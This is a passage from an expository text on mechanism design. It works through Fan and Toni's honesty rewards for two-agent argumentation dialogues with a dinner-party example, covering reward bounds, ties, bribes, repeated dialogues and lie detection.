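The reward also gives agents no reason to be accurate about why they object. The honest strategy requires an agent to state every preference it has against the claim, but one objection is enough to defeat the claim. An agent with several objections can therefore withhold all but one, or even replace a real objection with a fabricated one, without losing anything. The wife could reject meat and red by saying that she prefers fish with red wine, although her payoff from that meal is 0. The claim would fail, as it should, and she would still receive 1, but her husband would have a false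 idea of her tastes. Because the reward depends only on whether an agent objects, a designer can rely on the verdict more than on what the agents say in reaching it.

### Testing for a Nash equilibrium

Many games have no jointly best outcome, so Fan and Toni also let agents test the weaker claim that an outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Fewer objections count against this claim. For meat and red wine, the number of possible objections drops from six to two. The husband can object that he would rather buy fish if his wife buys red, and she can object that she would rather buy white if he buys meat.

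In Fan and Toni's account of this dialogue, the husband suggests that meat and red wine go well together and asks his wife to tell him if she disagrees. She replies that the pairing would be a poor choice if he preferred fish with red wine. He does not, and asks whether she would prefer white wine with the meat. She would not, so the claim stands. She would still rather have fish and white wine, but that would require both of them to change their purchases, so it is not a valid objection here and she can be honest without mentioning it.

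Payoffs and rewards are set in the same way for this test, except that v1 and v2 are now an agent's highest and second-highest payoffs when the other agent's action stays as claimed. If the wife buys red, the husband gets 2 from meat and 0 from fish, so his reward is 0. If he buys meat, she gets 1 from red and 0 from white, so her reward is also 0. Both spouses' rewards are 0 for all four possible claims about the dinner party. In the test for a jointly best outcome, both rewards were 1.

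The proof also carries over. An agent has a valid objection only if another of its actions would give it a higher payoff, given what the other agent does. If it has none, the claim yields v1, which is more than W, so it should stay silent. If it has one, the claim yields at most v2, which equals W, so it loses nothing by objecting.

Ties between objecting and hiding an objection are more common in this version. When an agent has only two possible actions and one gives a higher payoff than the other, a claim to which it can validly object gives it the lower payoff, which is v2 and therefore equal to W. The agent is then always indifferent between objecting and hiding. For example, the couple could both hide their objections to the claim that meat with white wine is an equilibrium. The claim would stand, and each would get 0, the same as from an honest dialogue. With three or more actions,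 a claim can give an agent less than v2, so hiding an objection can leave it with a lower payoff than raising it. If all of an agent's actions give the same payoff, there is no second-highest payoff, and Fan and Toni's definition does not specify a reward.

### Testing every outcome

A dialogue settles only one claim, so to find every jointly best outcome or every Nash equilibrium, the agents hold a sequence of dialogues, one for each outcome of the underlying game. The dinner party needs four, and a game with ten actions per agent would need a hundred. An agent's utility from the sequence is the sum of its utilities from the dialogues. If the couple are honest throughout, the results are as follows, with the husband's utility first.

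| Claim | Is it jointly best? | Utilities | Is it a Nash equilibrium? | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat, red | No, the wife objects | 1, 1 | Yes | 2, 1 |
| Meat, white | No, both object | 1, 1 | No, both object | 0, 0 |
| Fish, red | No, both object | 1, 1 | No, both object | 0, 0 |
| Fish, white | No, the husband objects | 1, 1 | Yes | 1, 2 |
| Total | | 4, 4 | | 3, 3 |

Both sequences give the correct answer. The first finds no jointly best outcome, and the second finds the two equilibria. Each failed claim earns the couple W, so they earn more from the first sequence than from the second.

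Because honesty is dominant in each dialogue, Fan and Toni infer that it is dominant in the whole sequence. An agent that gets the most it can from every dialogue also gets the largest possible total, as long as its conduct in one dialogue does not change how the other agent behaves in the next. They conclude that the sequence "implements" the search for jointly best outcomes or equilibria, meaning that the agents have dominant strategies that lead to the right set of outcomes. Because of the ties, they can also have dominant strategies that lead to a wrong set. If the wife hides her objection to meat and red in the first sequence, her total is still 4, her husband's rises to 5, and the couple identify a dinner as jointly best when none is.

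Adding up the utilities also treats each successful claim as if it led to its own dinner. In the second sequence, the husband receives 2 for meat and red and 1 for fish and white, although the couple are giving only one party. They learn from the dialogues that either combination would be stable, but they still have to decide which to serve.

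## How large must the reward be, and can it be too large?

In the dinner party, each spouse's honesty reward was 1, their second-highest payoff. A designer might want to pay less to save money, or more to break the ties that a reward of exactly 1 leaves. Fan and Toni prove that paying less does not work in general. They don't discuss paying more, but a calculation from their definitions shows that honesty stays dominant until the reward exceeds the agent's highest payoff.

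### Rewards that are too small

Fan and Toni establish the lower limit in a lemma, which states that honesty is not a dominant strategy if W is below v2. They prove it with a claim that gives A exactly v2 and gives B its highest payoff. A has a true objection, because some other outcome would give it v1, while B has none and stays silent. A gets W by objecting and v2 by hiding the objection. Since v2 is larger, A does better to hide it, and this one case is enough to show that honesty is not dominant.

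The wife is in this position when the couple discuss meat and red wine. If her reward is 0.5, she gets 0.5 by objecting and 1 by hiding her objection if her husband stays silent. He will, because this is his favourite dinner, so the claim stands when it should fail. The same happens with the roles reversed when they discuss fish and white wine. With rewards of 0.5, the couple would conclude from their four dialogues that two dinners are best for both of them, when none is.

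Some claims need a smaller reward. Let x be what the claim is worth to an agent, and suppose that the agent has a true objection, so x is less than v1. If the other agent is silent, the first gets x by hiding its objection and W by stating it. Honesty is therefore dominant for that claim if and only if

W ≥ x.

Meat with white wine is worth 0 to both spouses, so a reward of 0 is enough for that claim. The lemma's wording covers any dialogue, but its proof relies on a claim worth v2. A claim is worth at most v2 to an agent who has a true objection to it, so v2 is the smallest single reward that works for every claim. A designer could save money by setting a different reward for each claim, but would first have to know what each claim was worth to each agent, and with that knowledge would not need the dialogue.

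### Rewards that are too large

Now suppose that the claim is an agent's best outcome, so that x equals v1 and honesty means staying silent. If the other agent is also silent, the first gets v1 by staying silent and W by fabricating an objection. Honesty is dominant for this claim if and only if W is at most v1. Putting the two conditions together, honesty is dominant for every claim exactly when

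v2 ≤ W ≤ v1.

The wife's highest payoffs are 2 and 1, so her reward must be between 1 and 2. The table shows her best choice at five rewards when her husband is silent.

| Wife's reward | Meat and red (worth 1 to her) | Fish and white (worth 2 to her) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | hide her objection, for 1 instead of 0.5 | stay silent, for 2 instead of 0.5 |
| 1 | either, for 1 | stay silent, for 2 instead of 1 |
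| 1.5 | object, for 1.5 instead of 1 | stay silent, for 2 instead of 1.5 |
| 2 | object, for 2 instead of 1 | either, for 2 |
| 2.5 | object, for 2.5 instead of 1 | object falsely, for 2.5 instead of 2 |

For any reward W, an agent's best choice shows only whether the claim is worth more or less than W to the agent. That choice is honest only if W lies between the value of the agent's best outcome and the values of all the others.

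With a reward of 2.5, the wife would object even to fish and white wine, her favourite dinner. In this game her lie would not change the verdict if her husband were honest, because he has a true objection to that dinner. But if he shared her tastes and each had a reward of 2.5, both would object to their favourite dinner, and the claim would wrongly fail. They would object to the other three dinners too, so the dialogues would reveal nothing about their tastes.

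Rewards for whistleblowers have a similar pair of limits. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model an employee who can report an employer to a court. The employee receives a reward R if the court convicts the firm and pays a penalty f if the court acquits it. Let α be the chance that the court convicts an innocent firm, and β the chance that it acquits a guilty one. If the firm does not retaliate, the employee reports guilty firms and only guilty firms when

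βf/(1 − β) < R ≤ (1 − α)f/α.

For example, if both error rates are 10 per cent and the penalty is $100,000, the reward must be between about $11,000 and $900,000. If the error rates rise to 40 per cent, the range shrinks to between about $67,000 and $150,000. With no penalty, any reward would bring reports against innocent firms. Fan and Toni's dialogue has no court and no penalty, so the upper limit is v1 because only the prospect of losing its best outcome deters an agent from objecting falsely.

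### Breaking the ties

A reward of exactly v2 leaves an agent with a tie between accepting her second-best outcome and objecting to it truthfully. A reward of exactly v1 leaves a tie between accepting her best outcome and objecting to it falsely. A reward strictly between the two avoids both ties. With a reward of 1.5, the wife loses 0.5 if she hides her objection to meat and red while her husband is silent, and she loses the same amount if she objects falsely to fish and white. The midpoint makes the smaller of these two losses as large as possible. A smaller reward, such as 1.01, would also avoid both ties, but she would then lose only 0.01 by hiding her objection.

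Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, show when ties like these are harmless. When agents simply report their types, every combination of dominant strategies leads to the right outcome if and only if honesty is dominant and any lie that can change the outcome leaves the liar worse off in at least one case. They call the second condition "weak non-bossiness".

The second condition fails when W equals v2, because the wife can change the verdict on meat and red by hiding her objection and never loses by doing so. It also fails when W equals v1, but it holds for any reward strictly between v1 and v2, since no claim is then worth exactly W to an agent.

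Velez and Brown (2019), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, give a reason to expect such ties to cause trouble in practice. They consider only equilibria close to the behaviour that experimenters usually observe, in which people choose an option more often the higher its payoff, and choose options with equal payoffs equally often. They show that if a lie is also a dominant strategy and changes the outcome, every such equilibrium sometimes produces the wrong outcome.

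In the meat and red wine example, their model predicts that with a reward of 1, the wife, who can either object or stay silent, would hide her objection half the time. Her husband would stay silent, so the couple would reach the wrong verdict in half of such dialogues. With a reward of 1.01 or 1.5, she would always object in equilibrium. Fan and Toni's choice of v2 is therefore the smallest reward that makes honesty dominant, but a slightly larger one gives a much better guarantee of honesty.

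A larger reward still leaves one bad equilibrium. Suppose again that both spouses like fish and white best, and that each has a reward of 1.5. If each expects the other to object falsely, neither can save the claim by staying silent, and each gets 1.5 whatever they do. Neither loses by objecting, so both may object, and the claim fails. No reward can rule this out, because one objection always defeats the claim.

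Velez and Brown analyse a game with the same structure, in which two people would each prefer the other's house. They swap only if both ask to, so it is an equilibrium for neither to ask. This equilibrium is fragile because asking is never worse than not asking. People who choose better options more often will therefore ask at least half the time, and anyone who refuses to ask then does worse on average. Likewise, if each spouse is silent at least half the time, the other loses an average of at least half of 0.5, or 0.25, by objecting falsely, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

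### Why honesty is never strictly dominant

No value of W can make honesty strictly dominant, because the wife gets W whatever she says if her husband objects.

A more elaborate payment would not help either. If the designer paid the wife a bonus for objecting when her husband also objects, she would have a reason to object even to her favourite dinner. A bonus for silence would give her a reason to hide true objections. Because the designer can't observe her preferences, only what she says, the two payments have to be equal, which leaves her indifferent between objecting and staying silent.

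The designer could break this tie by letting a claim with one objector stand some of the time, say 1 per cent, instead of never. A claim with two objectors would still always fail. If the husband objected, the wife's silence would give her a 1 per cent chance of getting the claimed dinner instead of W. She would want that chance only if the dinner was worth more to her than W. Honesty would then be strictly dominant for any reward strictly between v2 and v1, but 1 per cent of the claims with only one objector would wrongly stand.

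A slight preference for honesty would also break the ties. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call an agent "partially honest" if it strictly prefers telling the truth whenever doing so leads to an outcome no worse than lying would. They show that if everyone is partially honest and preferences meet a further condition, a designer can achieve any desired rule in strictly dominant strategies. In the dinner party, partially honest spouses would strictly prefer honesty at any reward from v2 to v1, including the endpoints.

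This preference can be very small because a reward of v2 already removes the gain from lying. When Fan and Toni's score for hidden and invented items was the only incentive, the penalty for a lie had to offset that whole gain. A stronger dislike of lying widens the range of rewards that work. If the wife lost 0.2 from any lie, she would hide her objection to meat and red only if her reward was below 0.8, and would object falsely to fish and white only if it was above 2.2.

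### When a failed dialogue already has a value

So far, an agent has received W and nothing else when a claim fails. In practice, something usually happens after a failed dialogue. The couple might order a takeaway or cancel the party. Let c be what this fallback is worth to an agent, and p the payment that the designer adds. The agent then gets c + p when the claim fails, so c + p takes the place of W. Honesty is dominant when

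v2 − c ≤ p ≤ v1 − c.

If a takeaway is worth 0.4 to the wife, her payment must be between 0.6 and 1.6. If the fallback is cancelling the party, which is worth −1 to her because it would embarrass her, the payment must be between 2 and 3. If the fallback is worth between 1 and 2, she needs no payment. If it is worth more than 2, she prefers it to every dinner on the list and will object to all of them, unless the designer charges her for a failed claim.

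The fallback may also be uncertain. Suppose that after a failed dialogue each spouse tosses a coin to choose what to buy. The four dinners are then equally likely, so the husband's average payoff is (2 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75, and the wife's is the same. If they care only about averages, paying each of them 0.25 is enough, which is a quarter of the original reward. If a designer ignored the fallback and paid each of them 1.5, each spouse's total would be 2.25, which is above the upper limit, and both would object to everything.

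This adjustment assumes that the fallback does not depend on what the agents say. If the couple served whatever dinner the objector claimed to prefer, each spouse would have a reason to choose an objection for its consequences rather than its truth.

### What the scheme costs

With a reward of 1, an honest couple who test all four dinners to find a jointly best outcome receive 4 each, so the designer pays 8 in total. Each of the two best dinners is worth only 3 to the couple combined. With a reward of 1.5, the designer would pay 12.

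In general, if a game has N possible outcomes and k of them are jointly best, testing them all costs

(N − k)(W_A + W_B).

For a game with ten actions per agent, no jointly best outcome and rewards of 1, the total reward is 200. This total grows with the number of outcomes, even though most of the claims may be ones that neither agent was tempted to accept.

A designer can avoid much of this expense by changing who receives the money. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study an outsider who cannot change the rules of a game but can promise payments that depend on what the players do. In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 from the fast provider or 4 from the slow one, and half that if both agents choose the same provider. The outsider promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second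 agent 10 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast provider is now a dominant strategy for the first agent, and choosing the slow one is dominant for the second. They choose different providers, so the outsider pays nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the least an outsider must actually pay is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone from the desired strategies. For the dinner party, assume that a failed claim is worth nothing without a payment. When the couple discuss meat and red, the wife could gain 1 by hiding her objection, and the husband nothing by fabricating one. When they discuss fish and white, only the husband could gain, again by 1. Both spouses object to each of the other two dinners, so neither could rescue the claim by keeping quiet. The least total payment is therefore 2, instead of 8.

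The designer can reach this figure by paying W only to an agent who objects alone. If both object, neither receives anything. An agent whose partner is silent still chooses between the claim's value and W, and an agent whose partner objects gets nothing either way, so the reward must still lie between v2 and v1. But an agent who objects now loses the reward if the other also objects, so each has a reason to discourage the other from speaking.

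Testing for Nash equilibria costs the designer nothing in this game because the rewards for those tests are 0, but zero rewards leave every agent with a valid objection facing a tie. The limits on the reward are derived in the same way, with v1 and v2 calculated for the other spouse's claimed purchase. A single reward strictly between 0 and 1 works for both spouses in all four tests and gives each a reason to object when they should. Two of the four claims fail, so a reward of 0.01 would cost the designer 0.04 in total.

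## Does the result survive private payoffs, repeated dialogues and bribes?

An honesty reward must lie between v2 and v1, a range only the agent knows. Fan and Toni leave open how a designer should estimate it. Their proof also doesn't cover an agent who reacts to what the other has said or pays the other to keep quiet.

Most of the worked examples below use the dinner party, but none of them are Fan and Toni's. All of them treat payoffs as amounts of money, and all but one assume that an agent gets only W when a claim fails.

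### One reward for different types

Suppose a designer wants to know whether an outcome is an agent's best, but doesn't know whether the agent is Ruth or Sam. The outcome is worth 5 to Ruth, and no other outcome is worth more to her. It is worth 6 to Sam, but another outcome is worth 9 to him. Honesty requires Ruth to stay silent, which she will do only if the reward W is at most 5. It requires Sam to object, which he will do only if W is at least 6, so no single reward works for both.

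| Reward | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | stays silent, honestly | hides his objection |
| 5.5 | objects falsely | hides his objection |
| 6.5 | objects falsely | objects, honestly |

Setting the reward between the two limits is the worst choice, because both Ruth and Sam then lie. If the designer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of facing Ruth, a reward of 4.5 gives the right verdict 80 per cent of the time, but honesty is no longer a dominant strategy for every type. The problem arises because the claim is about how an agent ranks the outcome, while the agent's choice depends on how much the outcome is worth to them. Sam gets more from this outcome than Ruth does, even though it is only his second choice.

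More elaborate payments don't help. Hold the other agent's behaviour fixed, and let s be the payment if the claim stands and f the payment if it fails. Ruth stays silent only if 5 + s ≥ f, so f − s can be at most 5. Sam objects only if 6 + s ≤ f, so f − s must be at least 6, and so no payments satisfy both conditions. Nisan proves a general version of this result in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. If a change in one agent's values switches the outcome, the agent's value for the new outcome must have risen relative to its value for the old one. Replacing Ruth with Sam should switch the verdict from success to failure, but Sam values success more than Ruth does.

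In this argument, Ruth and Sam face the same two payments, s and f, because of the "taxation principle", which *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces to work from 1979 and 1981. In a truthful auction, the price of a set of items can depend on the other bidders' values, but not on the buyer's own. If two types of buyer could get the same items at different prices, the one paying more would imitate the other.

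For the same reason, the designer can't reliably estimate W by asking the wife for her payoffs, because she can gain by exaggerating them. Suppose the designer sets her reward at the second-highest payoff she reports. She could report a second-highest payoff of 100, object to all four dinners and collect 400. Even if the designer knew that no dinner was worth more than 2 to her and capped her reward at 2, she could collect 8 instead of the 4 she gets by being honest.

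Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, measures this temptation for people who describe themselves to an automated proxy that then acts for them. The most they can gain from a false description is the difference between the best result they could steer the proxy to and the result they get by being honest. For the wife with her capped reward, that difference is 4.

### What the designer has to know

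A single reward works for every type if there is a known gap between their best outcomes and all the others. The condition is

highest v2 of any possible type ≤ W ≤ lowest v1 of any possible type.

If every type's best outcome is worth at least 8 and no type's second-best is worth more than 5, any reward from 5 to 8 works. Ruth and Sam violate the condition because Sam's second-best outcome is worth more to him than Ruth's best is to her.

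The designer can sometimes know the gap without knowing anyone's tastes. If it is common knowledge that each spouse values one dinner at 2, another at 1 and the rest at 0, a reward of 1.5 works whichever dinners those are. The dialogue can still reveal which dinner each spouse likes best. But if payoffs can be any numbers between 0 and 10, there is no gap, because one type's best outcome may be worth 3 and another's second-best 7.

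What happens after a failed dialogue can also separate the types. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, those not yet mentioned are worth 0 to both Ruth and Sam, and someone picks one of the four at random after a failed claim. Failure is then worth an average of 5/4 = 1.25 to Ruth and (6 + 9)/4 = 3.75 to Sam. With an added payment p, Ruth stays silent if p is at most 3.75 and Sam objects if p is at least 2.25, so a payment of 3 works for both. Sam now has more to gain from failure because it might bring him the outcome he prefers. But this depends on the numbers. If Ruth valued each of the other outcomes at 4, failure would be worth 4.25 to her and she would stay silent only if p were at most 0.75, so no payment would work for both.

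The designer could instead ask, "Is this outcome worth more than 5.5 to you?" With a reward of 5.5, Ruth's objection and Sam's silence are both truthful answers. Whatever the reward, every type answers honestly when asked whether the outcome is worth more than that amount, so a designer who cares about amounts doesn't need a gap, but one who wants to know whether an outcome is best for both agents does.

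### The comparison with Vickrey prices

A Vickrey auction works even when bidders' values are private, because the auctioneer sets the price from a rival's bid and never needs to know what the item is worth to the winner. W, in contrast, depends on the agent's own payoffs.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a closer relative of the auction, does solve the couple's problem. Nisan presents it as a generalization of Vickrey's auction. Agents report what each outcome is worth to them, and the designer chooses the outcome with the highest total. In the version that yields Vickrey's prices, each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy whatever the agents' payoffs are.

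With two agents, each pays the amount the other loses by not getting its favourite outcome. In the dinner party example, meat with red wine and fish with white each give the couple a total payoff of 3. Suppose the designer breaks the tie in favour of meat and red. The husband pays 1, because his wife gets 1 instead of 2. She pays nothing, because he gets his favourite. After these payments, each has a payoff of 1.

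With these payments, the chosen dinner is best for both agents exactly when neither pays, because an agent pays nothing exactly when the other gets its highest payoff. If any dinner is best for both, it has the highest total payoff, so the designer will choose it or another that is equally good for both.

Fan and Toni ask whether setting the agents' utilities differently could also ensure honesty. VCG is one way to do this, and it needs neither prior knowledge of payoffs nor outside money. But it requires more than the dialogue does, because the spouses must state amounts and not just preferences, and the designer must be able to collect payments and make the couple serve the chosen dinner.

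### Partners who react to what they hear

Fan and Toni's result for a sequence of dialogues relies on a definition in which an agent decides what to say by looking only at the current dialogue. If agents can also consider earlier dialogues, the result fails.

Suppose the couple test meat with white wine and then meat with red, and both have rewards of 1. The wife objects to meat and white whatever her husband does. She then accepts meat and red only if he raised no objection to the first dinner. The husband's payoffs are:

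| Husband's choice in the first dialogue | Meat and white | Meat and red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| objects (honest) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| hides his objection | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The husband loses nothing by hiding his objection to meat and white, since his wife defeats the claim anyway, and hiding it gets him his favourite dinner in the second dialogue. His wife loses nothing by her strategy either, because she values meat and red exactly as much as the reward.

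The same thing can happen within a single dialogue. When the couple discuss meat and red, honesty requires the husband to raise the possibility that his wife prefers fish and white. If she would object only when he mentions it, he gets 2 by leaving it out and 1 by being honest. Fan and Toni treat a dialogue as if both agents chose their strategies at the same time, and they ask whether it could be modelled as an extensive-form game, in which agents move in turn. It could, but honesty would not generally be a dominant strategy in that game.

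The same limit appears in auction theory. Ausubel's *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* studies an auction of identical items in which bidders state how many they want as the price rises. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy if bidders learn only whether the auction is still open, but it need not be if they can see one another's bids. In Ausubel's example, a rival keeps demanding many items until another bidder's demand falls to a certain number, and then drops out. The other bidder may then gain by asking for fewer items than she wants. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends VCG to decisions made over time. Truth-telling is then an ex post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, as a version of the same work, *Dynamic Marginal Contribution Mechanism*, explains.

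In an ex post equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply to the other's, whatever private information they have. Honesty in the couple's sequence of dialogues is such an equilibrium if the rewards suit both spouses. An honest wife bases her objections to meat and red on her tastes, regardless of what her husband said about meat and white. He cannot influence her objections, so the argument for a single dialogue applies to each dialogue in turn. He doesn't need to know her tastes, but he must expect her to be honest, or at least not to punish him for honesty.

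This loss is smaller than it may seem. Nisan shows that an ex post equilibrium becomes a dominant-strategy equilibrium once the rules exclude every action that no type would take in that equilibrium. The wife's conditional acceptance is such an action, since no honest wife, whatever her tastes, would change her verdict because of an earlier objection. Ruth and Sam would still need different rewards under the weaker standard, because *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) proves the taxation principle for ex post equilibria too. Even the weaker standard can be hard to meet. In a comment on Ausubel's paper, Okamoto gives a counterexample to Ausubel's claim that honest bidding is always an ex post equilibrium, and modifies the auction to make it one.

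A designer can prevent reactions by keeping the agents' statements secret. If each spouse submitted sealed objections to all four dinners, neither could respond to the other, and honesty would again be dominant. The verdicts must also stay secret until all the objections are in, because if a dinner failed and the wife had not objected to it, she would know that her husband had. But the couple would no longer be having a dialogue, and they would lose whatever they might have learned by talking.

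A larger reward also helps. With rewards of 1.5, the husband still does better by hiding his objection if his wife reacts as before, getting 3.5 instead of 3. But she now loses 0.5 by accepting meat and red, so she has a reason to object instead. In the last dialogue, objecting to that dinner is never worse for her than accepting it and is sometimes better. If the husband expects her to see this, he has no reason to please her in the dialogue before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier dialogue. Ausubel uses a similar argument to rule out everything except honest bidding when the bids are visible. This kind of argument requires agents to trust each other's reasoning, which a dominant strategy does not.

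If W equals v1, even that trust is unnecessary. With a reward of 2, the husband gets 2 from every dialogue by being honest, whether or not his wife objects. No dialogue can give him more, so she cannot reward or punish him, and honesty is dominant even when she can react. The drawback is the tie at the upper limit, where he would also lose nothing by objecting falsely to his favourite dinner.

### Paying the other agent to keep quiet

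The husband can save meat and red wine more simply by paying his wife not to object. With rewards of 1, each gets 1 if she is honest. If he gives her 0.5 to hide her objection, he gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and she gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

In general, let x_A and x_B be what the claim is worth to the two agents. If B has an objection and A does not, A can afford to pay up to x_A − W_A for B's silence, and B will accept anything above W_B − x_B. Some bribe therefore benefits both if

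x_A + x_B > W_A + W_B.

For meat with red wine, the left side is 3 and the right side is 2. The condition does not hold for meat with white wine, which is worth nothing to either spouse.

At a reward of 1, the wife is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so even a tiny bribe is enough to make her lie. Theorists often assume that an indifferent agent will do what the designer wants, which Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, calls the "benevolence hypothesis". That assumption is unsafe when someone else has a reason to pay the agent to do the opposite.

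The couple may be able to strike a bargain without money. Over the four dialogues, she could hide her objection to meat and red while he hides his to fish and white. Each would then get 2 from one of those dinners, 1 from the other, and 1 from each of the remaining two, for a total of 5 instead of 4. Neither loses anything by keeping the bargain, so it needs no trust. The couple would report that two dinners are best for both, although no dinner is.

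Raising the rewards removes the incentive for both kinds of deal. With rewards of 1.5, a failed claim gives the couple 3 in total, the same as meat and red, so they gain nothing from a bribe. Exchanging favours brings each of them 6, the same as honesty. The designer can always set rewards high enough to prevent bribes while staying within the limits for honesty, because a claim that should fail gives at least one agent less than v1, so its total value is below the sum of the two agents' highest payoffs. When one agent has much more at stake than the other, the rewards may have to be close to v1. If the husband's payoffs were 10 and 0 and the wife's were 2 and 1, a claim worth 10 to him and 1 to her would require rewards totalling at least 11, out of a possible 12.

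Paying only an agent who objects alone is cheaper, but it makes bribery harder to prevent. If the wife objects to meat and red, she gets her reward and her husband gets nothing. Her reward would have to be at least 3 to match what they could share by letting the claim stand. But a reward above 2 would lead her to object to her own favourite dinner, so no reward prevents both the bribe and the false objection.

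VCG is open to the same bribe. If the wife reports that meat with red and fish with white are each worth 1 to her, the designer chooses meat with red and charges nobody. The husband then keeps 2 instead of 1, while she gets 1 as before, so he can pay her up to 1 for the false report.

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, shows how general the problem is. He calls a rule bribe-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting, either alone or in return for a payment from one other agent. If there are finitely many outcomes and any possible type can change gradually into any other, then under a bribe-proof rule no agent's payoff depends on what another reports. If preferences can also vary widely enough, the rule must ignore the reports. Mizukami (2003) reaches this last conclusion under weaker conditions.

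The dinner party shows why it matters whether payoffs can vary gradually. Suppose both rewards are 1.5, but meat and red may be worth any amount to the wife. If it is worth 1.49 to her, she should object, but she would lose only 0.01 by staying silent, and her husband would gain 0.5. He would therefore be willing to cover her loss. At any reward below his highest payoff, her payoff could leave her close enough to indifferent for him to bribe her. When the designer knows that every dinner is worth 2, 1 or 0 to her, she is never that close, which is why rewards of 1.5 were enough. The known gap between payoffs therefore protects against bribes as well as making a single reward possible.

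Schummer assumes that the two agents know each other's types and trust each other to keep the bargain. A husband who doesn't know his wife's tastes might pay for silence that he would have got for nothing. Suppose he thinks she will object to meat and red with probability r and otherwise shares his tastes. With rewards of 1, a bribe of 0.1 leaves him with 1.9 for certain, while offering nothing gives him 2 − r on average, so the bribe is worth offering if r is above 0.1. With rewards of 1.4, he must offer at least 0.4, which is worthwhile only if r is above 2/3. Higher rewards discourage bribes even before they remove the joint gain.

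In *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026) use this kind of uncertainty to prevent bribery. In their example, a developer stands to make £10 million from a hotel unless an auditor reports evidence of environmental harm. The regulator could stop the developer from bribing the auditor by paying her £10.1 million for the evidence. It would be cheaper to give the auditor and the developer each a secret random number between 0 and 1. If she reports evidence, a party wins £10.1 million if its number is at least twice the other's. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, so the expected cost is £5.05 million.

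A party with the highest possible number expects to win half the time, which is worth £5.05 million, so it would refuse £5 million, an equal split of the developer's £10 million. Parties with slightly lower numbers then know that anyone still willing to split has a lower number, so they refuse too, and the same reasoning applies to every number down to zero. An outside arbitrator who collected both numbers could still arrange a deal. Stapenhurst and Clausen prevent that by replacing the fixed handicap of one half with another random number, at the same expected cost.

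Their auditor can destroy evidence but not invent it, whereas anyone can invent an objection to a dinner. The method may still work for the couple if the prizes are small enough. Suppose the designer keeps both rewards at 1 and adds a prize draw whenever a claim fails. The prize is just over 1, which is what the couple could gain by saving meat and red. Depending on the number drawn, a spouse's expected reward would be between 1 and about 1.5, which is within the limits for honesty. If Stapenhurst and Clausen's result carries over, a failed claim would cost the designer about 2.5 on average, compared with 3 for two fixed rewards of 1.5. The spouses must not be able to show each other their numbers, because uncertainty about them stops the couple from agreeing on a bribe.

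## How large must the reward be when lies are rarely caught or cannot be checked?

Fan and Toni's reward depends on how a dialogue ends, so the designer never has to find out who told the truth. That works when one objection settles the matter, as in the couple's dinner. A witness's account of an accident or a customer's review of a plumber can't be settled that way, so to reward honesty there, the designer has to check for lies. The more often lies go unnoticed, the larger the reward must be.

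### The basic formula

Suppose a checker examines an agent's statement after the dialogue. The agent receives a reward B unless the checker flags the statement as a lie, in which case the agent pays a penalty F. The checker flags a lie with probability q, but also flags an honest statement by mistake with probability e. A successful lie brings the agent G, and a flagged lie brings it nothing. On average, the agent gets

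- (1 − e)B − eF if it is honest,
- (1 − q)(B + G) − qF if it lies.

Honesty is at least as good as lying when

B + F ≥ (1 − q)G/(q − e), provided that q is greater than e.

A flagged agent loses the reward B and incurs the penalty F. Lying raises the chance of a flag by q − e, so the extra expected loss, (q − e)(B + F), must outweigh the average gain from the lie, (1 − q)G. The formula leaves out any dislike of lying, which would lower the required B + F. The table shows the smallest B + F that works when G is 100.

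| Chance of catching a lie (q) | No false alarms (e = 0) | 10 per cent false alarms (e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 125 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.12 | 733 | 4,400 |
| 0.1 | 900 | no amount works |

False alarms barely change the required reward when the checker catches most lies, but they double it when q is 0.2. If e equals q, the checker flags honest agents as often as liars, so no reward is large enough.

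Suppose that lying about the peace was worth $3,000 to Organ, the tobacco buyer, and that the seller had a one-in-five chance of proving the lie and undoing the sale. With no false alarms, the reward and penalty would have to total $12,000, well above what Organ paid for the tobacco. If he could keep his profit even after the seller caught him, G would replace (1 − q)G in the formula and the total would rise to $15,000.

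The incentive to be honest depends only on the sum of B and F, but the split between them determines who pays. An honest agent receives B − e(B + F) on average. When q is 0.2 and e is 0.1, a reward of 800 with no penalty costs the designer an average of 720 per honest agent. A reward of 80 with a penalty of 720 deters lying equally well and costs the designer nothing on average per honest agent. With a smaller reward and the same total, honest agents would lose money on average and might refuse to take part. The second scheme also requires agents who can afford a penalty of 720.

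### When detection depends on the other party

Honesty is a dominant strategy only if the payment is large enough for the lowest detection probability q that the other party can cause. In a two-party dialogue, the other party is often the one who exposes the lie. Suppose A's lies are detected half the time if B speaks up and a tenth of the time if B keeps quiet. With G at 100 and no false alarms, a total of 100 is enough if A is sure B will speak up, but honesty is dominant only if the total is at least 900. If B's silence would make a lie impossible to detect, no sum makes honesty dominant, although honesty by both agents may still be an equilibrium.

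The payment must also be large enough to deter the lie that is hardest to catch. Omissions usually leave less evidence than fabrications. If the checker catches half of all fabrications but only a twentieth of omissions, and either kind of lie is worth 100 if undetected, a total of 100 deters fabrication, but deterring omission takes 1,900. If the designer pays only 100, agents may leave things out instead of making them up.

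### Truth bonds for witnesses

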